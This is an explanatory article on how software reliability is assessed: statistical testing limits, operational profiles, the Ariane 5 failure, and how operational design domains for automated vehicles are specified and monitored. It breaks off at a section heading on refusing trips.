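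Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for any programmer, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail on it. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million demands, but they actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

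Assessors could allow for joint failures if they knew how often these occur, but Butler and Finelli argue that measuring such a low rate is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate directly. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. An assessor who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

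Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that versions of a program are dependent but can never establish enough independence for an aviation-level claim. Littlewood reports that experiments consistently show that extra versions improve reliability to some extent, though nobody can tell by how much in a particular case. Cost used to be another obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions now that language models can write them cheaply. These versions may share mistakes too.

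### Driving without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same statistics to automated cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is treated as an independent test, the 3/p rule requires 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

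That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If people do die, the assessor has to estimate the death rate, and needs about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 per cent. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that automated cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if they really are.

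| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

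Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, and robotaxi fleets have since driven far more. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), so a car that matched the drivers of one decade might be worse than those of the next.

One response is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposes counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. By Bishop's reading of the RAND graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough. Thomas (2016) adds in a reply that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and as often. Bishop's proposal also assumes that the number of deaths per crash will stay about the same. That could be wrong if automated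 cars avoid minor collisions but sometimes fail to brake at high speed.

### Targets that testing can reach

Testing is good at exposing very unreliable systems. A program that fails on 1 in 100 demands has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests, and practically no chance of passing 3,000. Testing can also confirm a modest reliability target, as the Sizewell B tests did.

Faster computers have raised the level of reliability that counts as modest. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that speed, one core could complete in about four hours the 4.6 million tests needed to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure per test is no more than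 1 in a million. Some control programs accept so few inputs that testers can try them all. But Ashmore agrees that millions of hours of testing are hardly plausible for software whose reliability must be stated per hour.

Butler and Finelli accept that much of the difficulty comes from how often systems receive inputs. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time they calculated for an aviation-level target would fall from over a million years to 16 days. They doubt that many real systems are like this, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one.

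Engineers can also design a plant to depend less on its software. Littlewood reports that the original target for Sizewell B's software was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Experts judged that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, and a reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

A simple backup can support a stronger claim for the whole system. Littlewood considers a complex program that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and a backup so simple that engineers are 99 per cent sure it has no design faults. The pair never fails through a design fault if the backup is perfect, and Littlewood assumes the worst about an imperfect backup, that it fails whenever the main program does. The pair's probability of failure is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, provided that the main program's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect. Littlewood finds this independence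 assumption more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently.

The 99 per cent figure in this argument has to come from evidence other than testing. Such evidence can also justify a more favourable starting belief in the Bayesian calculation, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it is usually weaker than engineers suppose. If a company's development method has produced ultra-reliable software on all n of its previous projects, and the next project is comparable, an assessor who starts from ignorance would put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten previous projects, that is 11 in 12. Few companies have even that much evidence, because it takes years of use to establish that one product was ultra-reliable. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of fault, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may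 be wrong.

Ultra-reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and Littlewood says that recent airliners' safety records in service had matched the claims made for them beforehand. But engineers learned this only after long use, and equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

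In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini maintained that their basic argument still held. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the simulator and the oracle mattered more. Requirements had grown faster than the evidence. For example, the protection system for a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than 1 in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's whole protection system. They were also disappointed that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

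They would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and on the probability that a program has no faults at all. They also point out that they never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, although other writers had commonly credited them with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, and they think it absurd to apply the same figure to a few lines of reactor-protection code and to a national air traffic control network.

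## What happens to the result when use or software changes

The calculations for failure-free testing assume that testers draw demands in the proportions that occur in use, and that customers run the same program the testers ran. Neither assumption holds for long, because testers estimate profiles from incomplete data, users change their habits (sometimes in response to changes in the system), and developers release new versions.

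### How far a wrong profile can mislead

Let T(x) again be the probability of demand x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use. Take any set of demands, such as all handwritten invoices, and compare its share of the tests with its share of use. The *total variation distance* between testing and use is the largest difference of this sort for any set of demands:

**distance = largest |Q(A) − T(A)| over all sets A = ½ · Σ |Q(x) − T(x)|**

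The demands on which a program fails are also a set, and the probability of failure is the total probability of the demands in that set. The failure probabilities in testing and in use therefore can't differ by more than the distance between the two profiles. They differ by the full distance if the program fails on exactly those demands that are more common in use than in testing.

In the invoice example, printed invoices make up 90 per cent of the total at company A and 50 per cent at company B, and both other kinds are more common at B. If the invoices within each kind are alike at the two companies, the distance between their profiles is 40 percentage points. A program that read every printed invoice correctly and misread all the others would fail on 10 per cent of demands at A and 50 per cent at B, a difference of 40 points. The program in the example fails on 0.38 per cent at A and 4.35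 per cent at B, a difference of about 4 points, because it reads most photographed and handwritten invoices correctly. The distance is the worst-case change in failure rate for an assessor who doesn't know which invoices the program misreads.

Now suppose that testing supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but 1 real demand in 1,000 is of a kind that nobody tested, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar alphabet. The other demands arrive in the tested proportions, so the distance is only 0.001. If the program always fails on the untested kind, its probability of failure is

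**0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011**

or 11 in 10,000. In a million demands, the program fails on about 100 of the familiar ones, as the testers predicted, and on all 1,000 of the unfamiliar ones. More tests of the familiar kinds would not reveal this, however many the testers ran.

The error from a wrong profile adds to the failure probability, so it matters more when the claimed probability is smaller. The table shows the worst effect that a distance of 1 in 100,000 can have on three claims.

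| Claimed probability of failure | Worst case in use | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 in 1,000,000 | 1,000% |

Littlewood and Strigini argue that to support a claim of one failure in a million demands, rather than one in a thousand, an assessor has to account for kinds of demand that occur only about once in a million times. Few people know their users that well. A fast computer can run millions of tests in a few hours, but that doesn't correct errors in the operational profile.

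A small change to the inputs can also produce a large distance between profiles. If company A buys a scanner that makes every image slightly darker, every image in use might differ from every image in the tests. The distance could then be 100 per cent, even though the clerks can't see the difference. A program can fail on an input that is almost identical to one it handles correctly, so the assessor needs a separate reason, such as the results of a new test, to treat the dark images like the old ones.

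### Recalculating for a new mix of demands

If only the mix of known kinds of demand has changed, an assessor who knows the new shares can reweight the old results, provided that the failure rate within each kind has stayed the same. But the reweighted result can depend heavily on very few tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) gives an example in which a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand. If the test profile matches real use, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. But only six of the tests, or 0.2 per cent, covered the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2 per cent of real demands, the limit rises to 40 in 1,000, because six passes show only that the failure rate for that kind is below about 39 per cent, and 10.2 per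 cent of 39 per cent is about 4 per cent.

If a kind of demand was never tested, there is no measured failure rate to multiply by its new share, and the importance-sampling weight Q(x)/T(x) would require dividing by zero. The program might fail on none of these demands or all of them, so in the example of the unfamiliar alphabet, the overall probability of failure could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 in 10,000. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the new kind of demand.

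### Allowing for a range of profiles

An assessor who doesn't know the exact share of each kind of input can give a range for each one and work out the highest failure probability that any mix within those ranges would produce. Suppose company A expects 1 to 3 per cent of its invoices to be handwritten and 5 to 15 per cent to be photographed, with the rest printed. Its failure rate would then be between 0.34 and 0.83 per cent, and a cautious assessor would claim only the higher figure. This is a simple case of *imprecise probability*, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. HIP-LLM, a method for assessing language models, also uses it. The result holds only if the ranges contain the true shares and the list of input kinds is complete.

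Testers can also prepare for a wrong profile by running extra tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, if the profile misstates one kind's share by 10 percentage points, the worst case is 40 in 1,000. Another 300 failure-free tests of the rarest kind reduce that to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 more tests of each of the five kinds, which increases the total number of tests by half, the original limit of 1 in 1,000 holds for any error of up to 10 points.

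Guarding against small errors in the shares of rare kinds takes far fewer extra tests. A test plan of 4,600 demands with 50 very rare kinds needs at most 250 extra tests to give each of them at least five. But if any one kind might turn out to make up all the demands, each kind needs the full 4,600 tests.

### Certifying again without testing again

The use of a telephone exchange changes over its many years in service, as its owners add services and change how they market them. Retesting the exchange for each new pattern of use would be very expensive. *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* (Wohlin, 1995) proposes calculating the new reliability from records of the original test. Wohlin expects reliability to fall in most cases when use changes, because testers who follow the expected profile leave more faults in the rarely used parts of a program than in the heavily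 used parts.

The calculation needs an estimate of how many faults remain in each service. One way to get it is capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one inspector finds ten faults in the code, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. During testing, the team records which service contained each fault, how long each service takes to run and how often running a faulty service causes a failure. A computer then picks services at random, using the probabilities in the new profile, and adds up the running time until it reaches a fault that causes a failure. It removes that fault and continues to the next.

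In Wohlin's invented example, four services contain an estimated 15 faults, and the testers find and repair seven. The system then meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures. Under a new operational profile, the first six simulated failures come at intervals of 1 to 30 units, so the team should look for more faults before the use changes.

The method's weakness is its reliance on estimates of undiscovered faults, including how readily each would cause a failure. It also assumes that the structure of use stays the same and only the probabilities change. It can handle a shift in use from one existing service to another, but a new service would need its own tests. Wohlin acknowledged that only practical trials could show whether the calculated reliability matches what users experience.

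### Comparing field logs with the test profile

Once a system is in service, its operators can count the demands of each kind and compare their proportions with the test profile. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this, although they know of no definitive way to measure a test profile's accuracy, even once the true profile is known. If the proportions in service differ greatly from the test profile, the test result may not apply, and the assessor can use those proportions to reweight it.

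A close match between the tests and the logs is less informative, because handwritten invoices could make up 1 per cent of both while the handwriting gets worse. A log must also be long to show that new kinds of invoice are rare. By the 3/p rule, company A must log about 3,000 invoices without meeting a new kind to be 95 per cent confident that new kinds make up less than 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in a million, it must log about 3 million without meeting one. Either limit applies to next year's invoices only if they still resemble the ones in the log.

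### Changes to the program

Test results apply to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one and restart its evaluation from zero, because any change, like a bad repair, could make the program worse by any amount. Under this rule, if a developer alters one line of a program that has passed 4,603 tests, none of those tests count toward the new version.

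Under this rule, developers may have to repair even a good program and restart the tests. A program that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests.

Regulators' guidance leaves some room for judgement. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, calls for developers to correct any failure found in dynamic testing and retest the revised version. For modifications in general, it asks for an analysis of how the change affects the safety functions, with more rigour where more is at stake. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of nuclear regulators and safety organisations from nine countries, also covers compilers, which translate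 source code into machine code. If developers switch to a new version of the compiler, they must retest the affected software, even if its source code hasn't changed, unless they can show that the machine code is the same.

Engineers in other fields often carry evidence over from one version of a product to the next. Littlewood and Strigini describe how designers replace a weak part, show by testing that the new part is better, and conclude that the whole product has improved. A long series of small improvements, each with a good record in service, could in principle lead to very high reliability. But even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that cannot bear it. Some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better. Littlewood and Strigini think the argument from a better part to a better product needs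 at least a design whose parts interact in simple and well-understood ways, for example because separate hardware prevents errors from spreading.

How much old evidence an assessor can keep depends on how sure they are that the change did no harm. Suppose the old version failed on 1 demand in 10,000, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is just as good. If it is not, it might fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be about 1 in 100. If the new version then passes 1,000 tests, a very bad fault becomes implausible, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1.04 in 10,000. An assessor who discarded the old evidence would need about 30,000 tests to claim 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The reduction in testing depends on the 99 per cent figure, which has to come from an analysis of the change.

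### New features and old functions

A new feature can change a program's failure rate even if the feature works perfectly and the old code is unchanged. Suppose the makers of the invoice program add a phone app for sending in photographs. At company A, the share of photographed invoices rises from 9 to 40 per cent and the share of printed ones falls from 90 to 59 per cent. The overall failure rate rises from 0.38 to 0.66 per cent because staff now send in more photographed invoices, which the program has always processed less reliably than printed ones.

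Littlewood and Strigini point out that when only some of a system's functions are critical to safety, a change to a minor function can alter how often, and in what circumstances, people use the critical ones. They therefore think assessors may sometimes have to estimate a new operational profile and repeat the tests after any change, however small.

They are more optimistic about programs built from separate modules with clear boundaries. If a module has worked well in other systems, that record can help an assessor estimate the reliability of a new system that includes it. The record applies only if the new system uses the module in the same way as the old ones.

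### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 used a guidance unit from its predecessor, Ariane 4, with almost the same software. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, as they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function to run after lift-off.

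The function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might cause an error. They protected four, but left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert about 37 seconds after ignition.

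The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

In the formula for the probability of failure, F had barely changed, but Q had changed completely. The inputs that caused the failure had practically no chance of occurring on Ariane 4, but a normal Ariane 5 trajectory produced them. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, and no reweighting of their results could have predicted the failure.

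Testing the guidance unit with Ariane 5's trajectory could have revealed the fault before the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody ran such a test. In 1992 they also decided to use a software model of the unit, instead of the real one, in simulations of the whole flight. When investigators later ran the real software with data from the flight, it failed in the same way. The Board criticised the assumption that separate tests of the unit, or its previous use on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket. The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would from then on test the unit's electronics with simulations of real trajectories.

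The rule that any modification makes a new program would not by itself have prevented the accident, because the main change was in how the software was used. Caution about modifications may even have contributed. The Board presumed that engineers kept the unnecessary function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. It also found that the unit's specification did not list the operating restrictions imposed by its design. The Board wanted such a list to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, since engineers could have compared this unit's list with Ariane 5's trajectory and seen the mismatch.

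## How an operational design domain is specified

The Ariane 5 investigators wanted every critical device to come with a list of its operating restrictions. Companies that build automated vehicles write such a list, called the operational design domain (ODD), for each driving system they make. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The 2021 edition, as quoted in a concept paper from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent.

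A car's makers must name a domain before an assessor can design tests of whether the car drives safely there, because nobody can test whether a car drives safely in general.

An operational design domain describes the conditions that engineers designed a system for. ASAM warns against confusing these with the conditions that a vehicle actually meets. The industry consortium AVSC (2020) explains in its guidance on describing domains that the manufacturer defines the domain. A company with a weaker system can therefore declare a narrower domain.

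J3016 also grades driving automation by level. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver who must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver inside its domain, and if it can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. A robotaxi that serves only certain districts is therefore Level 4, however well it drives. A Level 5 system's domain has no limits to describe, so ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for describing domains, applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

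### The standard list of attributes

The ISO standard (ISO 34503) grew out of PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), published by BSI, the British standards body. The two taxonomies have the same three main branches. BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), which explains how to apply the international standard.

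| Branch | What it covers | Some of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and connectivity | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, daylight, cloud, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density, kinds of road user, emergency vehicles, the vehicle's own speed |

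Each attribute needs a measurable boundary. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Makers must also state the period and area over which they average the rainfall, because a car can encounter a burst far heavier than the district average.

Under ISO's rules, a domain that includes a broad category includes everything within it, so if a maker lists "rain" without qualification, the system has to handle cloudbursts too. Limits can depend on each other. For example, a system might drive at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

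### A worked example

PAS 1883 includes the operational design domain for a real trial, which the Capri project ran away from public roads in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The table lists the domain's main entries. For weather and road users, the project listed only what it permitted, so the exclusions in those rows are based on the assumption that it ruled out everything else.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
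|---|---|---|
| Place | Space shared with pedestrians and cyclists | Public roads of every type, parking areas |
| Surface type | Paving or a uniform surface such as asphalt | Loose surfaces such as gravel |
| Surface condition | Wet ground, small depths of snow or standing water | Ice, flooding |
| Surface damage | Cracks, swells | Potholes, ruts |
| Wind | Up to 15 metres per second | Stronger wind |
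| Rain | Up to 10 millimetres an hour | Heavier rain |
| Snowfall | Light or moderate | Heavy |
| Other road users | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised traffic | Motor vehicles |

Even this short domain has gaps. It gives no measurement for "small depths", and a second version, written in sentences, permits snow and standing water without limiting their depth. Neither version mentions fog, so a reader can't tell whether the vehicles may run in it.

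ASAM's OpenODD format addresses this kind of ambiguity. In *restrictive* mode, anything the maker does not list is outside the domain, so the Capri vehicles would have to stop in fog. In *permissive* mode, anything the maker does not exclude is inside it. ASAM recommends considering restrictive mode as the default, because engineers are unlikely to have designed a system for a condition that nobody thought of.

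### Domains that software can read

ASAM (2025) released the first full version of OpenODD in April 2025. Makers can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in the plain-text format YAML or in ASAM's language for describing test scenarios. One draft syntax in the earlier concept paper would state a rule like this:

`SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`

The software must be able to classify any situation as inside or outside the domain. It can also compare two domains. In ASAM's example, a city expects vehicles to cope with cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic, but a manufacturer's system can handle none of these. The comparison shows that the system must not drive in that city.

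ISO has separate names for the domains in such a comparison. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions where someone plans to deploy the vehicle, like the city's list. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, which the vehicle has to compare with its ODD while driving. The unqualified term *operational domain* means any set of conditions, real or simulated. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) attributes many misunderstandings to earlier definitions that were ambiguous and had no term for the operational domain. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the vehicle also needs a safe response to conditions outside its ODD.

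### Too many combinations to test

A system that can handle rain, darkness and roundabouts separately may fail at a roundabout on a rainy night. Testers would therefore like to try every combination, but each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations by the number of classes it has. The table uses the classes in PAS 1883 and adds "none" or "dry" where a condition can be absent.

| Attribute | Classes | Combinations so far |
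|---|---|---|
| Road type | 7 | 7 |
| Wind | 13 | 91 |
| Rain | 6 | 546 |
| Snowfall | 4 | 2,184 |
| Particles in the air | 6 | 13,104 |
| Surface condition | 8 | 104,832 |
| Daylight, low light or night | 3 | 314,496 |
| Cloud | 3 | 943,488 |
| Junction type | 16 | 15,095,808 |

These nine attributes give 15 million combinations, not counting traffic, road signs or speed. Some can't occur, such as a cloudburst under a clear sky. But even if nine-tenths were impossible, 1.5 million would remain, and testing each once would show very little about failure rates. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 100 for each combination would take 299 failure-free tests, or about 450 million tests in total.

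Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, add three dimensions: the objects and events a vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may develop. Only ten of each would turn 1.5 million combinations into 1.5 billion. Koopman and Fratrik hold that makers must either exclude each combination from the domain or ensure that the vehicle handles it.

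In practice, testers run a sample of scenarios. They select some conditions from the domain, such as a wet roundabout at night, and add behaviour, such as a cyclist pulling out. They then set the speeds and distances needed to run the scenario. ISO also calls for tests at the edge of the domain and beyond it, for instance to check that the system cannot be switched on outside the domain.

Coverage measures how much of the domain a set of scenarios has reached. The simplest measure is the share of classes that appear in at least one test. A stricter one is the share of all pairs of classes that appear together in at least one test. The table has 16 junction types and 13 wind strengths, which make 208 pairs, so covering every pair of classes takes at least 208 tests, and a well-chosen set need not be much larger. Such a set can expose a failure that two conditions cause together, but it leaves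 more than 99.99 per cent of the combinations untried and can miss a failure that requires low light, a wet surface and a roundabout at once.

High coverage also does not give a failure rate, because a test set that covers every class must include hurricane-force wind, no matter how rarely the vehicles will encounter it.

### Conditions missing from the list

Koopman and Fratrik criticise typical descriptions of domains as too simple. Their example is a list from the US road safety agency, which names road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience with automated vehicle projects, these other constraints are numerous and hard to list without a lot of practice. They include the informal signals drivers use to settle who goes first, out-of-date maps, temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, funeral processions, and chairs that residents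 put in the road to reserve parking spaces.

PAS 1883, published the year after Koopman and Fratrik's list, has entries for some of the conditions they mention, such as toll plazas and connectivity, but none for driving customs. They call their list "almost certainly incomplete". ASAM similarly holds that a domain can be complete only relative to a chosen set of attributes, and that more attributes can always be added.

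Makers can't ignore a condition just because it is rare. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, an event that occurs once in a million miles will happen every ten days, on average. Koopman and Fratrik therefore want makers to give a rigorous justification for any assumption that a condition is too improbable to matter. They also think a domain's specification should include how often its conditions are likely to occur, which the standard taxonomies don't require.

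### Human categories and learned systems

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that longer lists would solve the problem for systems that learn from data. If a mechanical part works only within a certain temperature range, a thermometer can show when it leaves that range, and its operator and designer understand the limit in much the same way. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the differences that change its output may not match any category on a human list. In one of their examples, an image-recognition network labels street art on a building as a bus. A domain description of that scene might read "city street, dry, daylight", which would not warn a reader of the error.

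Ryan and McDermid fear that testing against human categories will create false confidence, because people will assume that fog and rain are difficult for the network and clear days are easy. PAS 1883 offers some support for their concern. It grades snowfall by how far a person can see, but BSI notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as human eyes. Moderate snow may therefore affect a camera and a radar differently.

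Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to design the system, then probing the trained model to find the conditions in which it actually works. Where those conditions differ from the description, engineers could add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. This would be difficult because someone would have to translate the model's internal distinctions back into road conditions, and those distinctions could change with each retraining. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

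*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building the domain from recorded data instead of having experts draw its boundaries by hand. Each recorded sample anchors a kernel, a function that measures how close other conditions are to that sample. The resulting domain follows the shape of the data, which can be more irregular than a list of separate limits can describe. But engineers still have to choose which quantities to record, so the data may still miss a distinction that affects the network. Having plenty of data from some conditions also does not show that the system works in them.

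### Adding probabilities to a domain

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to turn a domain into something closer to an operational profile. Wiesbrock argues that a neural network will always make some mistakes, and that engineers can't find and repair a faulty line of code as they could in an ordinary program. Buyers therefore need to know the network's failure rate, which calls for acceptance testing.

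The method starts with a structured list of everything that can occur in the domain. This divides all possible situations into classes, and the modeller then has to give each class a probability. Doing so directly would take 15 million probabilities for the nine attributes above, so Wiesbrock instead asks for the overall frequency of each value of each attribute, such as how often it snows. That takes only 57 independent numbers, many of them available from weather services and similar sources.

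The modeller then describes how the attributes depend on each other. Suppose it is cold 30 per cent of the time and snows 6 per cent of the time. If a generator drew the two independently, 4.2 per cent of test cases would have snow in warm weather. The modeller adds the rule that snow falls only in the cold, and the software works out the combinations: cold with snow 6 per cent, cold without snow 24 per cent, and warm without snow 70 per cent. The overall frequencies of cold and snow stay the same.

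Many dependencies are looser. Temperature tends to rise towards midday, for example, but not by the same amount every day. The modeller sketches a typical curve F(t) for the temperature at time t. The software then looks for the joint probabilities p(T, t) of temperature and time that keep both overall frequencies and make the average distance from the curve as small as possible:

**minimise Σ |T − F(t)| · p(T, t)**

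A separate noise setting allows temperatures to stray further from the curve. A generator can draw test cases at random from the finished model, and testers can calculate how many they need. Wiesbrock's calculation allows for some failures and assumes that the system fails about half as often as the limit permits. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, testers need about 31,500 cases to have at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a system that good and at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting one that fails 1 time in 1,000. That is over ten times as many cases as the failure-free test requires, but a system that fails half as often as the limit permits would usually fail the failure-free test.

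Testers can also examine one group at a time by drawing cases for it from the model. Wiesbrock gives the example of an automated train that may fail to detect at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. Suppose it fails to detect 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the target, although the train fails to detect dark-skinned people 200 times as often. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately.

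Ideally, the modeller would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail on every case within a class. Wiesbrock admits this is hardly possible in practice, but reports experiments in which even rough probabilities gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing. At least one of those experiments used a simple example, so it is weak evidence that the same would hold for something as complicated as a city's traffic.

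The frequencies can also be wrong for a particular fleet. Weather records show how often it snows, but if passengers stay home on snowy days, snow will affect a smaller share of trips than of hours. Conditions missing from the original list have no assigned probability, so Koopman and Fratrik's objection still applies. ASAM's concept paper treats probability as an optional extension, so a maker can write a valid domain without it.

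A domain without probabilities still shows where a claim applies. The Capri results would not justify running the same vehicles on a public road or on ice. After a collision, an investigator could check whether the conditions had been within the limits. The domain does not show how likely a collision is within those limits. Raising the project's rain limit from 10 to 20 millimetres an hour would have widened the written domain without making the vehicles any better at driving in heavy rain.

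## How a vehicle is kept inside its domain, and where that fails

Automated vehicles stay inside their operational design domains through repeated checks before and during every trip. The system senses the conditions around the vehicle and compares them with the domain. If conditions are outside the domain, or soon will be, the operator can refuse the trip or change the route, and the vehicle can hand over to a driver or ask remote staff for help. If none of that works, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with most of these steps, and its recall filings give some of the reasons.

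### Sensing the conditions

A vehicle can use a map and satellite positioning to tell whether it is on a motorway, and a clock to enforce a rule against driving at night. But it has to detect conditions such as fog, deep water or a row of cones with the same sensors and software that it uses to drive. A system that drives badly in fog may therefore also fail to recognise fog and carry on as if the road were clear.

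Suppose a robotaxi's domain excludes dense fog, which occurs on 1 trip in 200. Its monitor misses the fog on a tenth of those trips and wrongly reports fog on 1 per cent of the others. These are the expected results for 20,000 trips:

| | Monitor reports fog | Monitor reports no fog |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy trips | 90 | 10 |
| Clear trips | 199 | 19,701 |

If tests support a rate of one failure per 10,000 trips within the domain, the clear trips should produce about two failures. The ten trips in undetected fog could produce up to ten more. Engineers could make the monitor more sensitive, but more than two-thirds of its fog reports are already false, and each false report can strand a passenger.

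Comparing conditions with the domain can also fail if a limit is vague, as with the Capri project's "small depths" of standing water. And a vehicle can detect a dangerous condition but respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

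### Refusing a trip or changing the route

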